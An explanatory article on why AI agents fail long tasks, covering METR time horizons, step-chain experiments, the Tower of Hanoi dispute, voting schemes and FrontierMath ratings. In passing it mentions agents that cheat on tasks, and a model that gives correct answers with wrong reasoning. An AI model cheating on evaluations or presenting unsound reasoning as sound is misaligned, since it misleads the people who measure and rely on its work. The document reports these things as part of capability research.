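Errors in the human times can also make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, but METR's times are three times the true value for half the tasks and a third of the true value for the other half. On tasks whose measured length equals the agent's half-life, average success would be 46%. On tasks measured at twice that length, it would be 32%, but an analyst who took the times as accurate would expect a constant rate to reduce it to 21%.

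A few odd failures can also change the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than its real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, so it stayed above 80% for longer but dropped to 50% sooner.

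The gap between people and AI systems is also hard to interpret. A human k of 0.37 may mean that people are better at repairing their mistakes. It may also come from the pooling that Ord mentioned, since METR's human curve mixes experts with people who lacked the right background or lost interest, whereas each AI system has its own curve. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because it did so well at 50% and only about average at 80%. It didn't, which left him "pretty puzzled".

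### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

Repeated runs are more informative than the curve. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third, and its results varied between runs only on the remaining third.

GPT-5's six runs of the same task all had the same result on about two-thirds of tasks of that length. If its 50% success rate meant an even chance on every task, all six runs would agree only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian report 83% agreement across many AI systems and task lengths, which suggests that GPT-5 isn't unusual.

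This is evidence against any account in which agents fail mainly through random slips at a common rate. A chain of routine steps can still produce the pattern, but only if error rates differ greatly between tasks of the same length. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task passes all six runs about half the time, and an agent with a 10% chance fails all six equally often. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the second task must be about 22 times as risky per minute as the first. Something other than length would then explain most of the difference in success rates, and the chain account doesn't identify it.

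The pattern is equally hard to explain if each task needs an idea that the agent finds by chance, with the same probability on every task. Constant results are easier to explain if the agent either knows the idea a task needs or can't find it.

An agent can also fail a task every time for reasons other than a missing idea. It may lack specialised knowledge, such as how a particular program behaves. It may make the same execution mistake on every run, or cheat each time and get no credit. The task may also be broken, or depend on a website that has changed since people attempted it. METR looks for some of these problems by having people review suspicious runs and by checking whether the agent had a large enough text budget.

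Models tend to fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Broken tasks would contribute to this correlation because every model would fail them, but so would tasks that work properly and are hard. The correlation therefore can't show how many tasks are broken.

Comparing one model with its successor is a better check. METR lists six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve, including three that it never solved. Opus 4.6 also never solved one of those three, but it solved another 83% of the time and the third every time, so at least two of them were not broken.

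A general drop in the error rate also can't easily explain the size of these jumps. The time horizon grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the two models. If Opus 4.5 had a 5% chance on a task, cutting a constant hazard rate by that factor would raise the chance to about 30%, far below 100%. Opus 4.6 seems to have gained something particular to those tasks, though not necessarily an insight. The task that went from 0% to 100% is a machine-learning research problem on which agents earn a continuous score, and METR counts a run as successful if the score reaches a threshold set by human results. A model that always scored just below the threshold could go from constant failure to constant success with a modest improvement. Opus 4.6 also does especially well at optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

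### Labelling tasks for novelty

If tasks of the same length differ so much, their other properties may explain which ones agents fail. An analyst tested this in 2026 by having GPT-5.4 label METR's tasks, except those that take a person only seconds. For each task, the model answered about two dozen yes-or-no questions while working inside the task's computer environment with the same tools as an agent attempting it.

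Several of the labels come close to the distinction between routine and insight steps. One was for tasks that need no new ideas, and another was for tasks that an agent can solve by combining approaches it already knows. A third, "short tasks in a trenchcoat", was for tasks with no single part that would take an expert 5% or more of the total time. GPT-5.4 also rated from 1 to 10 how much creativity each task requires. Presumably the engineer's database job would get the trenchcoat label and a low creativity rating, while the mathematician's proof would get a high creativity rating and no trenchcoat label.

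The analyst compared these labels with each task's residual, which is an agent's success rate on the task minus the rate METR's curve predicts from the task's length. They averaged the residuals over four models released in late 2025 and early 2026. If an hour of searching for an idea is harder for AI than an hour of routine work, agents should do better than the curve predicts on trenchcoat tasks and worse on creative ones.

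Almost nothing predicted the residuals. The three labels the analyst had chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set of labels, only the one for known approaches was significantly related to success in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

The result is weak evidence that novelty doesn't matter. The confidence intervals were too wide to rule out real effects. GPT-5.4 labeled the tasks without reference solutions, so it may not have known how to solve a task when judging whether the task needed a new idea, and the analyst checked only some of the labels by hand. Because the labels were yes-or-no, a small adaptation of a known method had to be grouped either with major discoveries or with no discovery at all. All the tasks are scored automatically, which probably excludes much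 of the work where new ideas matter most.

Another problem with residuals is that they will understate the effect of novelty if longer tasks usually need more new ideas. Residuals are what is left after the curve has accounted for length, and in that case the curve already includes part of the effect of novelty.

In an earlier analysis, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work "messy", including novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. The score combines many features, so it can't show how much of the effect is due to novelty, and the models were older. The 2026 study's analyst still thinks that some kinds of software task are much easier for AI than others. Their best guess is that agents do well on tasks that are similar to those in their training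 or that let them raise their score in small increments.

### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

A METR researcher has suggested five reasons why agents might do worse on longer tasks:

- Long tasks are vaguer. A one-minute programming task may ask for a ten-line function, but an eight-hour project requires choices about design, and models may have poor judgement about these.
- Long tasks need narrower expertise. METR leaves out long tasks that split easily into short ones, and many of those that remain are specialised problems in fields such as cryptography.
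- Long tasks take more steps, and each step is a chance for a random error.
- Long tasks produce transcripts unlike the ones a model saw in training. The agent may become less competent as a result, or self-conditioning may set in.
- Long tasks require an agent to manage its time and resources. Models are poor at judging how long their work takes, and often persist with an approach that isn't working.

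Only the explanation based on random errors treats a long task as a simple chain of routine steps. The researcher was sure that random errors were part of the answer, but warned against assuming that the error rate is constant or that the number of steps an agent takes is proportional to the time a human needs. They doubted that missing expertise explains much on METR's tasks, because models know a great deal about the relevant fields, though it might matter more on other tasks.

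GPT-5's results help a little in choosing between these explanations. Random errors are consistent with its varied results on a third of the tasks, but they don't explain why it always failed another third, unless those tasks carried a far higher risk of error per minute. Missing expertise or consistently bad judgement about design would explain the constant failure. Poor time management could produce either pattern, and it fits the 16 runs in which o1 gave up too soon.

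The list has no item for lacking the needed idea. The closest is persisting with a failing approach. A reminder to reconsider could be enough if the agent persists because it hasn't noticed that the approach is failing, but it wouldn't help if the agent can't think of anything else to try.

The researcher also gave another reason, that developers probably train models on many more short tasks than long ones. Short tasks are easier to make, and developers can train on more of them with a fixed amount of computing. This imbalance could have caused any of the five weaknesses, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

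### Differences between domains

Random errors per minute of human work also don't explain why horizons differ so much between kinds of work. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, though they were growing about as fast, with a lag of about two years.

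On one of those computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, though clicking a button is routine for a person. A short horizon in this domain mostly reflects a high error rate on one basic action, so it is weak evidence about the models' ability to come up with ideas. Making clicks more accurate might lengthen the horizon a great deal.

The length of a video, by contrast, has only a weak effect on how well models answer questions about it. METR suspects this is because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, it ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant segments. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

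In the November 2026 results, the models' main weakness was tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are the hardest to check automatically, so developers have the most difficulty training models on them by trial and error. The weakness could therefore come from a lack of ideas or of practice.

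Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures on how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than taking them from METR's measurements. A large gap is still plausible because work inside a company is messier and relies on knowledge not written into the task.

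Competitive programming is the clearest example of why a correlation between task length and failure doesn't prove that models are making errors over many steps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, human time predicts whether a model will fail even more strongly than it does on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the problems that take people longer are also harder in other ways. A contest problem can take an hour because its solution depends on an unfamiliar trick, even if the final program is short.

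The same could be true of much of METR's data. Tasks that take a person eight hours have more steps than tasks that take ten minutes, but they also tend to be vaguer, more specialised and less like a model's training. Statistical controls can separate the effects of these properties only if the suite contains enough tasks that have one without the others, such as long tasks that are entirely routine and short ones that need a rare idea. The suite's 228 tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, so there are few of either kind at any given length. Running agents more times on the same tasks measures each task's success rate more precisely, but doesn't help identify which property causes the differences between tasks.

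## Experiments that add steps without making any step harder

METR's suite has few long tasks that are entirely routine, but researchers can build them. They pick a kind of step that a model nearly always gets right, tell the model which steps to take, and keep adding steps. If the model starts to fail, the reason can't be that it lacked an idea.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built one of the simplest of these tasks. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to execute it.

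They first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, made by Alibaba and Google, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of only about 95% per turn.

Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge and most of the smaller ones could do a single step correctly. Each half of the step was also easy on its own, and the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly but had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.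 The models seem to have trouble carrying a value forward while doing something else.

### Why later steps go wrong more often

The chain formula assumes the same error rate at every step, but here the rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the rise didn't come from counting one early mistake repeatedly.

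Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. A model might get worse just because its context (all the text it has to take into account) grows, or because that context contains its own mistakes (self-conditioning). To separate the two, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a perfectly correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too made more mistakes when it contained errors. Earlier errors probably lead to new ones because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a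 text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, where they write out their working before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) may have taught these models to aim for a right answer instead of a probable continuation. The models also worked afresh at each turn, without referring to their earlier answers. Gemma models, which hadn't had that kind of training, were still less accurate after wrong answers even when asked to reason step by step.

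Other fixes had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the running total contains everything the next step needs. Some models did better at first when told to recheck their earlier sums, but rechecking used up their context sooner, and some made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Taking a majority vote over several quick answers, using as much text in total as step-by-step reasoning would have, helped only slightly.

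A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger in which the model had to number each record, add two integers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It answered without reasoning first. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never lost count. Serval then changed one of the model's own earlier lines to make the count ten too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

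The same count also failed at some point in every run when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, although this made the prompt only 14% longer at step 100. A list of the codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help, had the same effect. The extra text affected the model's addition much less, if at all. The model got worse at recognising repeated codes late in the task even without extra text. It missed no more of the recent repeats than before, but it missed many repeats of codes from 150 or more steps earlier and began to report new codes as old ones. So adding steps can make some later steps harder, even when every step looks the same, because there is more to remember. Serval found that larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes in recognising repeated codes, while a smaller one lost count even without extra text.

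### How far reasoning models get

Sinha and colleagues tested leading models by giving them all the words at once and looking for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reach that accuracy on more than six numbers. The reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table gives their results as a rate of uncorrected mistakes, assuming the rate stayed constant along the list.

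| Model | Steps completed at 80% accuracy | Implied mistakes per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These four models were all released in 2025, and many people would have called them roughly comparable at the time, but on this task the best lasted 18 times as long as the worst. The test has a weakness, because numbers can be added in any order and so a long list isn't strictly a chain of dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated it with products of small matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and again found that models needed written reasoning to make any progress.

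*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a model on computing MD5, a task in which each step depends on earlier results. MD5 is an old method for turning a text into a short fingerprint. It scrambles four large numbers through 64 rounds, and one wrong digit anywhere makes the fingerprint wrong. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, had exact tools for all the arithmetic. It only had to call them in the right order and copy the right numbers from one call to the next, 196 times.

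In the main set of runs, 34 produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs did not produce one, though some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped. Based on the finished runs alone, the model made a fatal mistake on about 0.25% of calls. Based on all 105 runs, the figure is about 0.8%. Both figures are below a 1% error rate, which would predict 14% success.

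Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, from 40 to 47, and no successful run did, so some of the failures were not random slips. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the exact tools, with a vote over three answers. The arithmetic stayed reliable, and nearly all the remaining failures still came from the first copy passing on a wrong number.

Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. This is hard to reconcile with the running-total experiment, in which the reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning and may even have benefited from losing it. The two experiments used different models, and their tasks differ because the hash requires the model to keep its place in a long procedure. Still, Pai and Xian's result shows that clearing the context doesn't always help.

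### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment of this kind, which started an argument about whether AI systems can reason at all, used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

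*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this puzzle and three others. The models had to list every move without running any code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at around seven or eight disks, and with a few more their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they were well below their length limit. The paper concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

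One of Shojaee and colleagues' own results suggests that the difficulty was in execution instead. They put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance didn't improve, including on a checkers puzzle. This resembles Lorge and Solomon's test of telling the solver the key idea, and by that test the models had trouble with the remaining steps. Shojaee and colleagues took the result as further evidence of weak reasoning, since following a method ought to be easier than finding one. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models plainly had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong.

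River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, gave almost the opposite result. It resembles Lorge and Solomon's puzzle, but with actors and their agents instead of wives and husbands. With three pairs and a boat for two, it takes only 11 crossings to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four, whereas it could make around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Errors accumulating over many moves can't explain such an early failure. Each crossing is harder to choose, because most of the tempting ones lead to a dead end or break the rule. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had also seen fewer examples of the puzzle in training, which would make its steps less routine.

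*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made several objections, the first about the length of the answers. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a move takes about ten of them, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. The models failed at well below 12 disks, but someone who repeated the experiment had found them stopping early and saying, in effect, that the pattern continued and the list was getting too long. An automatic scorer counts such an answer as a failure.

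Another objection was plainly right. The original paper had scored models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but that puzzle has no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. There were too few trials for reliable statistics, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen. Still, the result is good evidence that lacking a method wasn't why they failed.

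In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models' first mistakes came far too early for output limits to matter, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. They also ruled out random word choice as the cause, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when they switched it off. On River Crossing, they noted that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

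The reply about early mistakes is convincing as far as output limits go, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. A simple chain of equal steps also doesn't predict where the mistakes occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. By the standard method, the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are the same as the whole ten-disk solution, so the model was failing sooner on the same moves. That may be partly chance, since there were only 25 attempts at each size. If the difference is real, a long task can make a model work worse from the beginning, before any mistakes or text have piled up.

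In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so long answers can't have been the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, mostly because they kept cycling through legal moves.

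The clearest contrast in this dispute between long puzzles and hard ones probably comes from the River Crossing results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. They used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with just four or five pairs and a boat for three. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one can row back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is over. When it holds three, there is no such pattern, and few sequences of moves work at all. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which had defeated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difficulty depended on the solver as well.

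### A million moves without a mistake

If models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because small errors add up, catching the errors should be enough to solve it. Meyerson and colleagues solved it this way with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason before answering, and called it separately for every move. In each call, the model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out the rest of the history, so neither a long context nor a record of old mistakes could affect the model.

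At each move the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong answers agree with each other. Then

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing n moves is this number to the power n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, the chance of finishing a million moves is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would have a chance of about 98% with a lead of eight. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so making the task a thousand times longer requires just a few more votes per move.

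Splitting the task into single moves makes voting affordable. If each call had to produce a long block of moves, a vote would be correct only if every move in the block was right. With a 1% error rate per move and blocks of 1,000 moves, the cost would be about 23,000 times as high as with single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with a lead of three votes, and it solved the puzzle without one wrong move. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. To make that nearly true, they discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers often meant that the model had become confused, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on the same move more often than chance would explain. Even with it, a few moves remained oddly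 difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

This is strong evidence that a model that fails a long task may already be able to do every part of it. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they included the strategy to separate execution from insight.

### When one step is wrong every time

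Voting lowers accuracy when a model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of success from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. The player must swap n red checkers on the left of a row with n blue ones on the right, with one gap between them. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. With 13 of each colour, this takes 195 moves, fewer than an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. As in the million-move experiment, the models had the complete strategy in their prompts and made each move in a separate call.

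In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never rose above 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With a separate call for each move and a vote on the answers, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

These steps need no insight, and a person would call them routine, but they were hard for the model. Pushkin and Abbé found that it usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. In the examples they examined, it had dropped or added one checker in a long row of identical letters. Different models had trouble with different steps. With voting, GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% of those with 16. Going from 15 to 16 added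 moves but made the task easier, presumably because the longer puzzle happened to avoid the positions the model copied badly.

Extreme splitting makes such a mistake permanent because the next call receives only the new position, which doesn't show that a checker is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. In their alternative, they still request one move at a time, but when the answers disagree, they have the model write out the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before. They discard any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then use the remaining sequences to vote on the disputed move.

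The new method helps because a model may get a step wrong when it starts at that step but right when it starts earlier. On the hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With the new method, o4-mini solved 56% of the 12-checker puzzles and 76% of the 13-checker ones, and GPT-5.2 solved all of the 15-checker ones. A single 13-checker solution by o4-mini took about seven million tokens, nearly five times as many as plain voting.

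So the best amount of context is somewhere between none and the full history, where old mistakes can lead to new ones. It probably varies by model and task. The exact sizes at which these methods fail are also likely to be out of date, because GPT-5.2 is well behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Tasks that come with a plan

All these experiments either give the model a plan or use a puzzle whose solution it almost certainly knows already. Pushkin and Abbé argue that plenty of real work is like this, citing restructuring code, operating software tools and translating proofs into formal language, but they don't estimate how much. The engineer's database job would be like this once someone had decided how the new records should look, but most of the difficulty may lie in deciding that.

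A model that can write a program for a perfectly specified task, such as the Tower of Hanoi, doesn't need to work through the steps itself, and most agents now have a computer to run the program on. The long routine jobs that a model still has to do step by step are those a simple program can't do, such as checking several hundred contracts for the same unusual clause. Voting is harder to use for these jobs because two correct answers may use different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether answers mean the same thing, but this adds a new source of error.

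Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by rereading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that earlier mistakes leading to new ones contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. These figures are rough, because an agent may keep repeating a bad search because it has no better idea, not because of its earlier mistakes. Real tasks may also have several good plans, and many mistakes can be undone.

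Finding the steps is a separate problem. Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting models split a task themselves and vote on the split. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into easy parts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists whether reliability over long tasks "scales at all" as an unsettled question.

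A rough comparison suggests that chain length isn't the main limit on how well models do on METR's tasks. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with 80% reliability. If a person needs five seconds to look up and add each one, that is about three hours of work. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of only about half an hour. The model must therefore be more likely to fail during an hour of software work than during an hour of adding. Some of that extra risk may come from steps that need a new idea, and some from steps that look trivial to a person but that the model keeps getting wrong, like the miscopied checkers.

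## Mathematics problems rated for insight and for execution

Software work involves both finding ideas and carrying them out, and METR's data don't record how much time goes to each. In mathematics, experts have tried to rate the two separately for problems in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched in 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for the set that typically take a specialist hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each answer is a whole number or another exact object that a program can check, and a guess is supposed to have less than a 1% chance of being right. The best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems.

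Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes the definitions of the ratings from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. Background is how much mathematics the solver has to know, from advanced high school level to specialised research. Creativity is the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the hours the expert would then need to compute the answer. The two add up to roughly the human completion time. For the mathematician who spent seven hours looking for a substitution and one hour writing out the proof, creativity would be seven and execution one.

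### Which rating predicted failure

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares a model's results on mathematics problems with ratings by the people who wrote them, who had scored the problems from 1 to 5 for background, precise execution and creativity. Deep Think, a Google model from 2025, solved 29% of the problems, which came from FrontierMath's first three tiers and run from advanced undergraduate work to early research.

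| Rating | Correlation with Deep Think's success |
|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 |
| Precise execution | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more knowledge or precision, but their creativity rating made little difference. Epoch AI found the same pattern for most of the other models it tested. At face value, this means poor execution and missing knowledge explained more of the failures than missing ideas did.

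All three correlations are weak, though. The precision rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success. With around 300 problems, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so part of the gap between precision and creativity could be chance.

The answer key also had mistakes. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, together more than 40% of the problems in those tiers. Some corrections may not have changed an answer, but some of the Deep Think answers marked wrong may have been right. These mistakes could have produced some of the correlation with precision, because people who write problems, too, are most likely to make mistakes in long, delicate calculations.

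People also find it hard to judge how much creativity a problem will require from a model. Dan Romik, a mathematician who helped with the evaluation, wrote a problem that he thought needed a creative leap. Deep Think didn't solve it, but o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, did, which amazed him.

### Knowledge and calculation in place of ideas

Epoch AI suspects that creativity ratings predicted so little because a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. One contributor believed that the formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

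For example, a variant of one of the public sample problems requires the solver to recognise a known procedure for sorting a list and then use a formula that a mathematician published in 2020. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, though it attributed it to the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by computing small cases and guessing the pattern. A person who didn't know the formula would have needed an insight to find it, but the model relied on memory or a lot of arithmetic.

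Access to the literature also seems to have helped more than repetition. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* recorded which problems various models had ever solved. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had, in half as many runs, and Epoch AI attributes this to its ability to search the web. GPT-5's result is roughly what one would expect if many of the unsolved problems needed ideas that more attempts couldn't supply.

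### When only the final answer counts

Alternatively, FrontierMath may have required less creative work than its authors intended. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this argument about o3-mini, which solved 32% of the problems when it could run code, according to OpenAI. The essay's author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, had tried the same model on school competitions that require proofs, where it did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade.

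The author blames the format. In contests where the answer must be a number, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly before time runs out. A creative problem can have a numerical answer, but the author had helped choose problems for such contests and found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. OpenAI also reported that the model scored 28% on the third and hardest tier, barely below its overall score. The author guesses that a similar share of problems at every level turned out to need few ideas.

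Some of this evidence is shaky. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored only 11%, and it did much better on the first tier than on the other two. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, so the author wasn't comparing like with like. The author's example of a problem the model couldn't solve is also a doubtful case of missing insight. The problem is whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved it. A commenter who had written problems for FrontierMath called it easy and very standard, and had written training material on the method.

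A better example is a 2024 Olympiad problem that Epoch AI gave to Deep Think. A snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start but remembers where the monster was. The task is to find how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of crossing.

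The answer is three attempts. On the first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets that row's monster. If the monster isn't at either end of the row, the snail can pass it on the left or the right and then step in underneath it, where the rest of the column must be clear. The next row's monster can block only one of those two routes. A monster at the end of the row takes a little more work. The problem needs almost no knowledge and very little calculation, so few contest problems come closer to testing insight alone.

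Deep Think never solved the problem in ten tries. In four, it gave the correct answer, three, but with completely wrong reasoning. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would have scored it 40%.

### How the hardest tier fell

Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research problems to FrontierMath in July 2025. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which apparently solved one problem using a 2011 preprint. The June 2026 revision left 43 problems in the tier, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. On the revised set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%.

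Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the last problem in it that no AI system had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His comparison is better evidence of mathematical understanding than the score, because it concerns the method. But the best models now fail on so few of the problems that the ratings can no longer explain much about them.

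An analysis of an earlier model gives some idea of what those failures were like. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, which Naskręcki wrote with the help of Claude Code, follows 11 attempts at a fourth-tier problem of his own. The official solution has seven steps, each needing a different insight. Every attempt found at least part of the first two steps, but only one reached the right answer.

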